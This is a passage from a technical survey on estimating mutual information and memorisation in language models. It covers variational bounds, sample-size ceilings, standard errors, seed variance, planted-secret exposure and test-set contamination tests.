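The InfoNCE estimate is ln K minus a classification loss, where K is the number of candidates. It can't exceed ln K because the loss can't fall below zero. The ceiling is log₂ 128 = 7 bits with 128 candidates and 10 bits with 1,024, and each further bit requires twice as many candidates. To certify the 54.72 bits that McAllester and Stratos estimated for translated sentences, InfoNCE would need at least 3 × 10¹⁶ candidates per sentence. When an estimate is close to the ceiling, the true value may therefore be much higher.

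Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their estimates become erratic when the mutual information is large. Suppose Y is a serial number with 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely values, and X is a copy of it. The mutual information is 20 bits, and the density ratio is 2²⁰ for a matching pair and zero for any other. Suppose also that a researcher has a perfect critic and averages over 1,000 shuffled pairs. In about 999 samples out of 1,000, none of the shuffled pairs matches. The NWJ estimate is then 21.4 bits, and the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is infinite because it contains the logarithm of zero. If one shuffled pair does match, NWJ gives −1,491 bits and Donsker–Varadhan gives 10. The expected value of the NWJ estimate is exactly 20 bits, but the researcher could not learn this from one sample. InfoNCE with 128 candidates would give 7 bits almost every time.

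Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that this problem is general. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. For MINE, the same expression is a lower limit on the variance when n is large. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation of NWJ is at least 1.5 bits when the true value is 10 bits, and at least 47 bits when it is 20. A better critic cannot fix this. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, give a version of a still more general theorem, by which any lower bound that holds with high confidence needs a sample exponential in the information.

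Donsker–Varadhan is a lower bound when the average over shuffled pairs is exact, but MINE estimates that average from a sample and then takes its logarithm. On average, this makes the subtracted term too small and the estimate too high. Poole and colleagues point out that the estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. They recommend training the critic by any method and computing the final estimate with a formula that remains valid on samples, such as NWJ.

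Poole and colleagues also constructed a range of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the average over the K candidates contributes to the normalising term. The bound is NWJ at α = 0 and InfoNCE at α = 1, and in between its ceiling is ln(K/α) nats. With 64 candidates, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 6 bits to 12.6 but also increases the variance.

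"On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information" tested these bounds on 20-dimensional Gaussian data, for which a formula gives the true mutual information, and raised the true value in steps during training. In a harder version, one of the variables was mixed and cubed, which disguises the relationship without removing information. NWJ fluctuated widely, while InfoNCE was steady but levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size. On the harder task, the best estimates came from interpolating between the two bounds with α = 0.01. No setting gave both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch small, even though fresh data was unlimited and the critic could not overfit.

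The number of candidates also affects the amount of computation. A critic that reads both items together needs a separate pass for each combination, so a batch of 128 pairs takes 16,384 passes. A critic that encodes each item separately and then compares the encodings needs only 256, but in these tests it usually did worse with NWJ. The choice of critic made less difference with InfoNCE.

These difficulties are smaller when the language model itself generates the text, because the model's own probabilities are then the true distribution of Y given X, provided the text is sampled from the full distribution without cutting off unlikely tokens. Poole and colleagues give two bounds for cases where this distribution is known. Both compare the probability of an output under its own context with its average probability under a set of K contexts. Including its own context in the average gives a lower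 bound, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. For a model that reports the witness's word with 90% probability, the bounds at K = 2 are 0.266 and 1.268 bits, and more contexts narrow the range. The result measures how much the context affects what the model writes, but not whether what it writes is true.

### Three consistency tests

For real data the true value is usually unknown, so researchers can't check an estimator against it. Song and Ermon proposed checking whether its results at least behave like mutual information. Their tests have three requirements:

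1. If X and Y are independent, the estimate should be zero.
2. Processing X or Y should not add information. Appending to Y something computed from Y, for example, should leave the estimate unchanged.
3. Two independent copies of the same problem, taken together, should give twice the estimate of one.

They used images of handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. X was an image and Y was its top few rows. For the second test they added a copy of the image to X and a smaller piece of the image to Y, and for the third they used two unrelated images. They compared InfoNCE, MINE, their own new estimator, SMILE, and a generative method that trains separate models of X, of Y and of the pair, then subtracts the pair's loss from the sum of the other two.

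None of the four methods passed all three tests. The generative method did not return zero for independent variables, and it failed the processing test on the photographs. MINE failed the processing test on the digits. On the third test, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE worked only when Y contained very few rows. With more rows, their estimate for two images was about the same as for one, when it should have been twice as large. The generative method passed this test almost perfectly.

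A loss gap is a generative estimate, so it works well for large amounts of information, where comparisons with shuffled pairs break down, but poorly for small amounts, where the errors of the separate models are as large as the quantity itself. The estimate of −2.38 bits that McAllester and Stratos found for shuffled news articles fails the independence test in the same way. To run this test on a loss gap, the researcher must fit the model again on the shuffled pairs. If a model has learned to assign 90% probability to the witness's report and is not refitted, its loss on random reports is 0.737 bits above that of a coin toss, which shows only that it still assigns the reports that probability.

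SMILE is MINE with the critic's scores limited to a fixed range when computing the average over shuffled pairs. This stops a few rare pairs with very high scores from dominating the average. Song and Ermon found that its variance could be nearly a hundred times lower than that of NWJ, with similar bias. But limiting the scores means that SMILE is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, so it can overestimate the mutual information.

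### What work from 2025 and 2026 has improved

Mutual information can be estimated accurately in high-dimensional data when the dependence is simple. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, hid a relationship between ten underlying variables in data with 500 dimensions on each side. When the true value was 4 bits, a few hundred samples were enough for an accurate estimate. At 8 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 stopped at 7, and SMILE's overestimate grew with the dataset. A new version of SMILE, which penalises the critic for encoding individual examples too precisely, stayed close to 8. But when they spread 4 bits over 100 underlying variables, the estimates recovered only part of the information, even with 100,000 samples.

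Their procedure also repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data and reports failure if the results don't follow a straight line. This improves on methods that always return an estimate, but the result is still not a guaranteed lower bound, because the procedure uses held-out data to decide when to stop training and then reports the value computed on the pairs the critic was trained on.

Newer methods do better on some kinds of data and worse on others. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared three families of estimators on many kinds of data and found "no universal winner". On simple low-dimensional data, methods that need little compute and use distances between neighbouring points beat the neural bounds. When mutual information was high, the best performer was MINDE, which uses diffusion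 models and recovered about 100 of 128 nats (144 of 185 bits) on Gaussian data. It recovered only 50 nats after they rescaled each variable to be uniform, which doesn't change the mutual information. MINDE also tended to overestimate when there were few samples.

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE failed on the raw CIFAR-10 photographs, but when Foresti and colleagues first compressed the photographs with a trained image network, the errors fell to 0.05 nats or less for true values of up to 2.3 nats. Compression can't increase mutual information, so any lower bound that holds for the compressed photographs also holds for the originals.

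Two other methods give up the guarantee to gain other advantages. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on samples from 625,000 artificial distributions with known mutual information to predict the value directly from a dataset. The network needed about half as many samples as the next best method and gave well-calibrated uncertainty ranges. Its accuracy depends on the new data resembling the artificial data, and no inequality fixes the direction of its errors. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE by adding a reference class to the K options, which removes the arbitrary amount in the critic's scores. The scores then give the density ratio itself, and averaging its logarithm gives an estimate that ln K does not cap, but an imperfect critic can make that estimate too high.

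Language models can also serve as critics without further training. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) asked a model for the two probabilities in log P(y|x) − log P(y), the information in a single pair. In a word-association experiment, 94% of people who saw "shove" answered "push", a word that made up only 0.05% of answers overall, so the information in this pair is 10.9 bits. Prompts that list a few candidate answers make the estimate of P(y|x) too high, because the model has to divide all the probability among them. If the true answer has a probability of 20% and the other listed answers have 5% between them, the estimate rises to 80%, which adds 2 bits. Woodrow and Piech added an "other" option, which gave the best estimates of P(y|x) on all three of their datasets.

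On two of the three datasets, the main source of error was again the baseline P(y), the overall frequency of an answer, which the model estimated from a description and a few examples. The best rank correlation with the true values was 0.78, which is high enough to sort pairs by how informative they are but does not support a claim about the number of bits.

The table gives the direction of error for a fixed model or critic on fresh data. Unless noted otherwise, this direction holds on average, and a single sample can err in the opposite direction.

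| Estimate | What the researcher must know | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Barber–Agakov: H(Y) minus loss with X | The true entropy H(Y) | Too low |
| Loss without X minus H(Y\|X) | The true distribution of Y given X | Too high |
| Loss without X minus loss with X | Nothing beyond the two losses | Either |
| vCLUB | The true distribution of Y given X, for the guarantee | Too high with that distribution, otherwise either |
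| Donsker–Varadhan | The exact average over shuffled pairs | Too low |
| MINE (Donsker–Varadhan on a sample) | True and shuffled pairs | Either |
| NWJ | True and shuffled pairs | Too low, with a variance that can grow exponentially |
| InfoNCE | True pairs and K − 1 random alternatives for each | Too low, and never above log K in any sample |
| SMILE | True and shuffled pairs, and a limit for the scores | Either |

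## Check what a finite sample can certify

Variational bounds hold for averages over a whole distribution, but researchers have only samples. When the information is large, estimators that compare true pairs with shuffled ones either reach a ceiling or become erratic. McAllester and Stratos proved that every possible method of computing a guaranteed lower bound from samples has a ceiling.

### The ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

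Suppose a method takes N independent pairs of X and Y and returns a number B. Suppose also that, for every possible distribution, B is no higher than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any N of 50 or more, with a probability of at least 0.96,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

The ceiling is 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits, so doubling the sample raises it by only 2 bits. A thousand pairs can certify at most 27 bits, and certifying 100 bits takes about 9 × 10¹³ pairs.

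The ceiling exists because a sample reveals almost nothing about outcomes too rare to turn up in it twice. If you draw 1,000 cards, with replacement, from a box of a million different cards, no card comes up twice about 61% of the time. The entropy of a draw is just under 20 bits. A box of 2¹⁰⁰ different cards has an entropy of 100 bits, and 1,000 draws from it will almost never contain a repeat. A method that reported more than 20 bits whenever all 1,000 cards were different would be wrong about 61% of the time on the smaller box, but a 99% guarantee allows it to be wrong at most 1% of the time. So it can't report more than 20 bits on the larger box either. The same argument applies to mutual information, because the mutual information between two discrete variables is never greater than the entropy of either one, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the entropy.

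The full proof does this for an arbitrary distribution. McAllester and Stratos leave the kN² most probable outcomes unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over another kN². The altered distribution has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). It differs from the original only in outcomes so rare that N draws hardly ever contain one of them twice. As long as none of these repeats, the numbers of outcomes that occur once, twice and so on are distributed the same way under both distributions, and these counts are the only information in a sample that helps estimate an unknown entropy. The method's bound must hold for the altered distribution, so it almost always stays below ln(2kN²) on the original as well. With k = 34, that limit is 2 ln N + 4.2, and the probability of exceeding it is just under 4%.

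For comparisons between two distributions, such as true and shuffled pairs, the ceiling is lower still. If a fraction 1/N of a distribution q is replaced with a distribution p, the KL divergence from p to the mixture is at most ln N, yet N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of all coming from the q part. A guaranteed lower bound on the KL divergence therefore can't exceed ln N, even if the researcher knows p exactly. Ozair and colleagues state the same limit when both distributions are known only from samples. The original paper on MINE claimed that a moderate sample is enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to an inequality applied to the critic's score, although the estimate depends on the score's exponential.

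These results limit guarantees that hold for every distribution, but a method that makes assumptions can do better when the assumptions are right. Foresti and colleagues show that for MINDE, the estimator based on diffusion models, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, provided the distributions are smooth and no single dimension carries much information. When one does, small errors become large ones. For example, two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 9.5 bits, and lowering the correlation to 0.999998 reduces this by half a bit.

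### Why an upper bound on entropy escapes the limit

A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, and a modest sample is enough to measure it. If the loss on each item lies between 0 and F, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the average over N independent items is within

F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of the true average. The error shrinks as 1/√N, however large the entropy is. For a million sentences with losses between 0 and 1,000 bits, the error is at most 1.6 bits with 99% confidence. From the same million sentences, no method could guarantee a lower bound on the entropy of more than 47 bits.

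A model has already assigned a probability to every outcome, including those missing from the sample, so its loss on any outcome is at most F. A lower bound on the entropy, by contrast, has to rule out every better predictor, including ones nobody has built. McAllester and Stratos find it unsurprising that samples don't provide such a bound, which they compare to a proof that superintelligence cannot exist.

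This also explains why the Barber–Agakov bound can certify a large amount of information. If the researcher knows H(Y), only the loss with X has to be estimated, and the error in that estimate shrinks as 1/√N. This is consistent with the theorem, because knowing H(Y) excludes most of the distributions that the guarantee would otherwise have to cover.

### The difference-of-entropies estimator

When H(Y) is unknown, McAllester and Stratos recommend giving up the guarantee. Their difference-of-entropies estimator trains one model to predict Y without context and another to predict Y from the context X, then subtracts the second loss from the first. Because both losses come from fitted models, the estimate can be too high or too low.

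They tested the estimator on 128-dimensional Gaussian data, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. They trained every method for 3,000 steps on 128 fresh pairs per step. The table's values are in nats, and they call InfoNCE "CPC" in their paper.

| True value | Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | Difference of entropies, logistic models | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
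| 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 18.42 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 104.16 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 |

InfoNCE stopped at ln 128, the maximum for this batch size. The difference of entropies gave an estimate of 104.18 nats, within 2% of the largest value. That estimate is accurate but not a guaranteed lower bound, because one could certify at most 31 nats using all 384,000 pairs.

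The test conditions favored the methods in two ways. First, McAllester and Stratos tuned each method's settings, such as its learning rate, to bring the final estimate as close as possible to the true answer. Nobody can do that with real data, so the table shows each method at its best. Second, the models suited the data, which was Gaussian. Some models were also Gaussian, and others used the logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape.

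Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, repeated the test after cubing each component of one variable, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The original estimator then had a large bias. Ni and Lotz replaced its simple models with a single flexible neural network that produces both losses, switching off the connections from the other variable to get the loss without it. This network had a smaller bias on the cubed data, though it still underestimated large values of mutual information. Two separate networks of the same type were also biased on the cubed data when the true value was near zero, and using one shared network removed that bias. This supports the practice, described earlier for translation, of training one model to work both with and without context.

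*ML-PWS* (2025), which introduces a method for experimental time series, recovers a lower bound from two losses by computing both from one model of Y given X. The prediction without X averages the model's predictions over all values of X, weighted by how often each occurs. A poor model then lowers the estimate, possibly below zero, but cannot make it too high. For the model that is 99% sure of the witness, averaging over the two possible reports gives 50/50 and an estimate of 0.323 bits, below the true 0.531. When X is a long document, however, the average covers an enormous number of possible documents, and a sample of them may miss the few that make Y likely. This makes both the baseline loss and the estimate too high.

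### What shuffled pairs can check

The estimates mentioned earlier, 120.34 bits for related news articles and −2.38 for shuffled ones, come from the same paper's test on text. McAllester and Stratos used LSTMs, chose the version of the model with the lowest loss on validation data, and computed the losses on separate test data. The training set held 68,348 pairs of articles. Even a sample of that size could certify no more than 39 bits for an arbitrary distribution, so the 120-bit estimate depends on the assumption that the two models fall about equally short of the best possible predictions.

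The model's average loss was 1,131.74 nats per article without the related article and 1,048.33 with it. If a better model for the first case had lowered that loss by just 1%, the estimate would have fallen by 16 bits.

Shuffled pairs are a useful control because the correct estimate for them is known to be zero. A large positive estimate would reveal a problem, for example that the model given X had trained better than the baseline. But an estimate near zero does not validate the estimate for the true pairs. Both models have the same task when X is irrelevant, so their weaknesses mostly cancel, but a relevant X can make up for weaknesses of the baseline. For example, if the baseline has never learned who the president is and the related article names the president, the model given X gains bits that a better baseline would already have had, and shuffling would not expose this.

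*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs its full analysis on two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The equivalent check for a claim that some training data lowered a loss is to compare two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the data.

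### Held-out text and the choice of prompt or checkpoint

The 1/√N error assumes that the researcher fixed the model before looking at the test text. Overfitting breaks this assumption most obviously, as in the earlier example of the memorised coin flips. The risk is greater when one of the compared models has an extra input, because even a random input can help that model tell training examples apart and memorise the answers. Researchers should therefore compute both losses on text that neither model trained on, and split the data by document so that part of a test article can't end up in the training set.

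Choosing among several versions breaks the assumption too, even if no model ever trains on the test text. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts, and the error in each measured gap is independent, with a standard deviation of 0.004 bits per token. The largest measured gap will overstate the true gap by an average of 0.0075 bits per token, an effect known as the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this problem is easy to overlook with prompts because choosing one leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Trying several checkpoints and reporting the best has the same effect.

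Studies of accuracy scores indicate the size of the problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two automatic search methods to find prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. Choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same questions gave results 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points higher, on average, than choosing it on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other. The effect is much larger with few items and many rounds of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly revise an instruction and keep the revisions that score well. After 19 rounds, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high with the smallest selection sets and 1.8 points too high with the largest.

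The remedy is to choose prompts on one set of documents and report the gap on another. This need not take much extra scoring. In the study of self-improvement loops, scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items estimated the gain more accurately than the loop's own figures did with selection sets of that size. The baseline should also get the same search as the model. If a researcher tries 20 prompts for the model and one for the baseline, some of the gap will reflect the extra search, even on fresh documents.

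A researcher can also mislead readers by measuring gaps on many texts and reporting only the ones that stand out. If the true gap is zero on all of 20 texts, on average one measured gap will still be statistically significant at the 5% level. The model-comparison package *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the results for every comparison made, including those the researcher might not have reported.

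### Variation between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 50 million parameters five times on 6 billion tokens. They attributed a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats (0.0039 bits) per token to the seed and only 0.00063 nats to the finite set of 204,800 test sequences, so more test text would hardly have reduced the overall variation. The variation between seeds was up to three times as large with higher learning rates or smaller batches.

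Loss can also vary more between training runs when training data are scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats (0.0118 bits) for a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million training tokens. Changing only the initial parameters or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.0002 to 0.0032 nats, depending on the batch size and other settings, for models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on three different samples of a billion tokens.

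The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or 0.0054 bits per token for the model of Ajroldi and colleagues and 0.017 for the one trained on 200 million tokens. A gap of 0.01 bits between two single runs would therefore be weak evidence for the first model and no evidence for the second. The seed can even change the sign of a difference. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training on artificial sequences before any natural text lowered the loss on a test of verbatim retrieval with two seeds and raised it with the third.

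A claim that one particular model predicts a text better than another requires no further training runs, but a claim that a certain dataset teaches models something requires several runs with different random seeds, because it is also about what the dataset would do in other runs. A few runs may still miss an unusual one. *PolyPythias* (2025), a public collection of 50 training runs at five model sizes, found that training was mostly very consistent but that a few runs were outliers. When only one run is available, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from the variation among that run's last few checkpoints.

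Repeating the training doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of test text, since every run uses the same text. Training curves have the same limitation, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In one of Wang's examples, one model scored higher than another on 500 programming tasks throughout training, but the difference was only 1.7 standard errors after accounting for the choice of tasks. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints removed enough noise to raise the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

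### Standard errors for correlated tokens

To find out how much a gap depends on the choice of test text, the researcher computes the gap for each document. The standard error of the average gap is the standard deviation of these gaps divided by the square root of the number of documents.

Suppose 400 documents of 500 tokens each show an average gap of 0.01 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.08 bits per token across documents. The standard error is 0.08/√400 = 0.004 bits per token, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 80 tries.

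Tokens in the same document are not independent, because a model that knows the subject of an article will do better on many of its tokens at once. In this example, the 200,000 tokens are equivalent to only 62,500 independent ones. Treating all 200,000 as independent therefore makes the standard error too small. If the gap on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the standard error comes out as 1/√200,000 = 0.0022 bits. This wrongly puts the gap 4.5 standard errors from zero, which chance would produce about once in 130,000 tries.

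Documents can be correlated too, for example when several report the same event or come from the same website. The standard error then needs an extra term, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives as

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of documents, dᵢ is the gap on document i and d̄ is the average gap. The sum runs over all pairs of different documents from the same group, counting each pair in both orders. The bootstrap is an alternative that recomputes the gap on many random samples of the data, drawn with replacement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* uses the bootstrap with several paraphrases of each question, and resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

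Computing the gap document by document also removes most of the variation in difficulty. If the losses themselves vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per token, scoring the two models on separate sets of 400 documents would give a standard error of 0.035 bits, nearly nine times as large as in the example. Comparisons between seen and unseen text include this variation because they use different documents, so they need far more text to detect a gap of the same size.

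More text doesn't reduce errors that all the documents share. If the researcher introduces every document with the same sentence, and one model handles that sentence badly, the measured difference in loss will be wrong by about the same amount with 400 documents as with 400,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied the equivalent problem in evaluations where one model grades another's output. Standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and grader were 53% to 70% too small, and this understatement became more misleading as the number of items grew. Measuring loss doesn't require a grader, but the result still depends on the wording of the context, so researchers should repeat the measurement with several wordings.

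Standard errors are also unreliable when the gap comes from a few rare documents. Suppose a model has memorised one document in every thousand, which lowers its loss by 3 bits per token on that document and has no effect on the others. The true average gap is 0.003 bits per token. A sample of 400 documents has a 67% chance of containing no memorised document, in which case both the measured gap and its standard error are zero. If the sample contains exactly one, the measured gap is 0.0075 bits per token, more than twice the true value. A researcher who suspects such a pattern should look at the gaps on individual documents and include the kinds of document likely to have large gaps.

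## Design a test whose baseline is known in advance

Many of the difficulties so far arise because nobody knows the entropy of natural text. Researchers can avoid this by generating part of the training text at random, because they then know how well a model could predict that part without having seen it.

Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin 20 times, writes down the sequence, and later finds that a model has a loss of 10 bits on it. The entropy of the sequence is 20 bits. A model that had never seen the sequence could reach this loss by luck, but that is unlikely. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, and the model's probabilities for them add up to 1, so it can give a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ or more (a loss of 10 bits or less) to at most 2¹⁰ of them. The chance that the coin produced one of these is at most 2¹⁰/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

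If a model has no information about a uniformly random text, the probability that its loss on that text is k or more bits below the text's entropy is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This bound holds for a single text and any model, however badly calibrated, and doesn't require a second model. The ceiling McAllester and Stratos proved for guaranteed bounds does not apply here, because it concerns distributions the researcher doesn't know.

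### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, made the whole training set random. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then has an entropy of log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence has 704 bits. Since the tokens are independent, there is no pattern to learn, and a model can get well below 11 bits per token only by storing the training data in its weights. For N sequences,

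stored bits = 704 × N − total loss on the N training sequences

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, with the training set as Y and the trained weights as X. Scoring the model on its own training data is valid here because the researcher wants to measure the memorised data.

The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. (One caption in the paper gives this model's capacity as 23.9 MB, but 25.1 million bits is only about 3.1 MB.) Across 16 combinations of depth and width, the models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. The paper's headline figure of 3.6 comes from fitting a line to such results. These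 models used 16 bits of memory for each parameter. Doubling that to 32 raised the average only to 3.83.

To check the estimate, Morris and colleagues used it to predict how much a model would store with sequences of 4 to 256 tokens and vocabularies of 128 to 4,096. The predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) used the same method and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6.86 million parameters would store 5.4 million bits, about a fifth of what Morris and colleagues measured. Song and Ye trained transformers with two layers and a single attention head. Each of their examples was a four-token input with one random label, and they counted only the information in the labels. The two studies differ in architecture, data and training, and neither shows which of these explains the gap.

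Both figures measure how much a model stored under a particular training recipe. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may not find the weights that store the most, so Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound on capacity. One of their models stored less from the two largest datasets, of 4 and 8 million sequences, than from smaller ones, and they expect that more training would have raised the total. Multiplying a large language model's parameter count by 3.6 therefore doesn't give the amount it knows.

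A model that can memorise its data may not do so. Song and Ye studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. On arithmetic problems with a general rule, some of their smaller models had enough capacity to memorise every answer but learned the rule without delay.

### Planted secrets

A researcher can also hide one random string in an otherwise ordinary training set. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small LSTM on the result. They measured the model's loss on this sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The true number had the lowest loss, 14.63 bits. The second lowest was 18.56 bits, for a number that differed from the true one in one digit.

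Carlini and colleagues turned the secret's rank among the candidates into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Rank 1 among 10⁹ candidates gives an exposure of 29.9 bits. If the secret had no effect on the model, every rank would be equally likely, so an exposure of k bits or more would have a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. The median exposure would be 1 bit, and the secret would have a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first.

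Exposure differs from a loss gap. Someone with no information about the number would need 29.9 bits to encode its digits, and the model needed at most 14.63, so the loss gap is at least 15.3 bits, or about half the exposure. The model gave the true sentence a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. Its most likely first digit was 0, but the secret began with 2, so a user asking for a random number would probably never have seen the secret. But anyone who could score all the candidates could have picked it out. If scoring the candidates identified every number a researcher might plant, the weights would contain all 29.9 bits, and the loss gap would reveal only part of them.

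Scoring every candidate is often impractical. If the researcher scores 1,000 random alternatives and the secret has a lower loss than all of them, that supports an exposure of about 10 bits and no more. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the candidates' losses and extrapolated. The extrapolated exposure can exceed the true maximum, and it depends on the curve's shape where the researcher has no data.

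Exposure varied greatly between training runs. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a secret's exposure reached about 10 bits after one insertion, and the model had fully memorised the secret after four. In Smart Compose, a Google feature that completes users' emails, exposure reached only 10 bits after 10,000 insertions into a far larger training set.

Planting random text has since become a common way to study memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same exposure formula for codes hidden in fine-tuning data. Comparing the true code's probability with that of other codes can reveal a slight increase even when the model never writes the code.

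### The order of a test set

Planting a secret requires access to the training data. For a model that someone else has already trained, *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses randomness already present in benchmark files, which usually list their questions in an arbitrary order. This order should be no more predictable than any other for a model that never trained on the file, but it may be more predictable for a model that memorised it.

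The researcher measures the model's total loss on the questions in their published order and again after each of m random shuffles. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a loss at least as low) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles has a loss as low as the published order, p is 0.01. If the published order was random, a model that never saw the file has at most a 1% chance of producing a p-value this small. This bound holds exactly for a benchmark of any size. The shuffles contain the same questions as the published order, so differences in difficulty, topic, date or style cannot cause the gap in loss.

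This version of the test can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), and each shuffle requires scoring the whole benchmark again. Oren and colleagues therefore also divided the file into blocks, shuffled the questions within each block, and tested whether the published order had a lower loss than the average shuffle. This second test can give much smaller p-values for the same computation, but they are only approximate when the number of blocks is limited.

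Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets to see how many copies of a test set are needed for detection. Both versions of the test missed all three test sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared ten or more times. For those seven, the block version gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In a further experiment, detection became possible at around four copies. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out that the file appeared once in a model's training data. The test can also miss training on the same questions in a different order or wording.

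The main difficulty is establishing that the published order was random. Some files number their questions or group them by subject, and such an order may be easier for a model to predict even if the model has never seen it. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test gave a positive result even for models that could not have trained on MMLU.

Later studies applied the test to benchmarks in many languages. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma, and *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) uses the same method. These findings depend on the assumption that the benchmarks' order was random, which nobody can prove from the files alone. Oren and colleagues ask the creators of future benchmarks to shuffle their questions and state that they did.

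### Reference models for ordinary text

For ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the baseline. When Morris and colleagues moved from random strings to web text, they replaced the known distribution with a reference model, a second model whose loss stands for how predictable the text is in general. They then compared two code lengths for each text. The first uses only the reference model, and the second uses whichever of the two models gives the text a higher probability. The difference is

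memorised bits = max(0, log₂ [model's probability / reference model's probability])

Because this estimate can't be negative, noise raises its average. Suppose a model has memorised nothing about a set of texts, and the logarithm in the formula is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 bits. The formula turns negative values into zeros, so the average is 2 bits per text. Over a million texts, that would look like 2 million bits of memorisation. Even if the model's loss is 5 bits higher than the reference model's on average, the formula gives an average of 0.4 bits per text.

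When the reference is the true distribution, as it is for random strings, luck can add at most 1.44 bits per text on average (the integral of 2⁻ᵏ from zero to infinity). This limit does not hold for an imperfect reference model. A researcher can estimate the inflation by applying the formula to similar texts that the model did not train on.

The estimate can also be too low. The reference model that Morris and colleagues used had also trained on the texts in question, along with many others. If the reference model memorised part of a text, that part does not count as memorised by the model under study.

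The choice of reference model also affects what the result means. Memorisation measured against the reference with the lowest loss rose and then fell as the training set grew. Morris and colleagues explain that the smaller models had begun to learn general patterns and, on average, predicted worse than this reference. The measure excludes anything the reference model also predicts, so the fall does not mean those models had less information overall.

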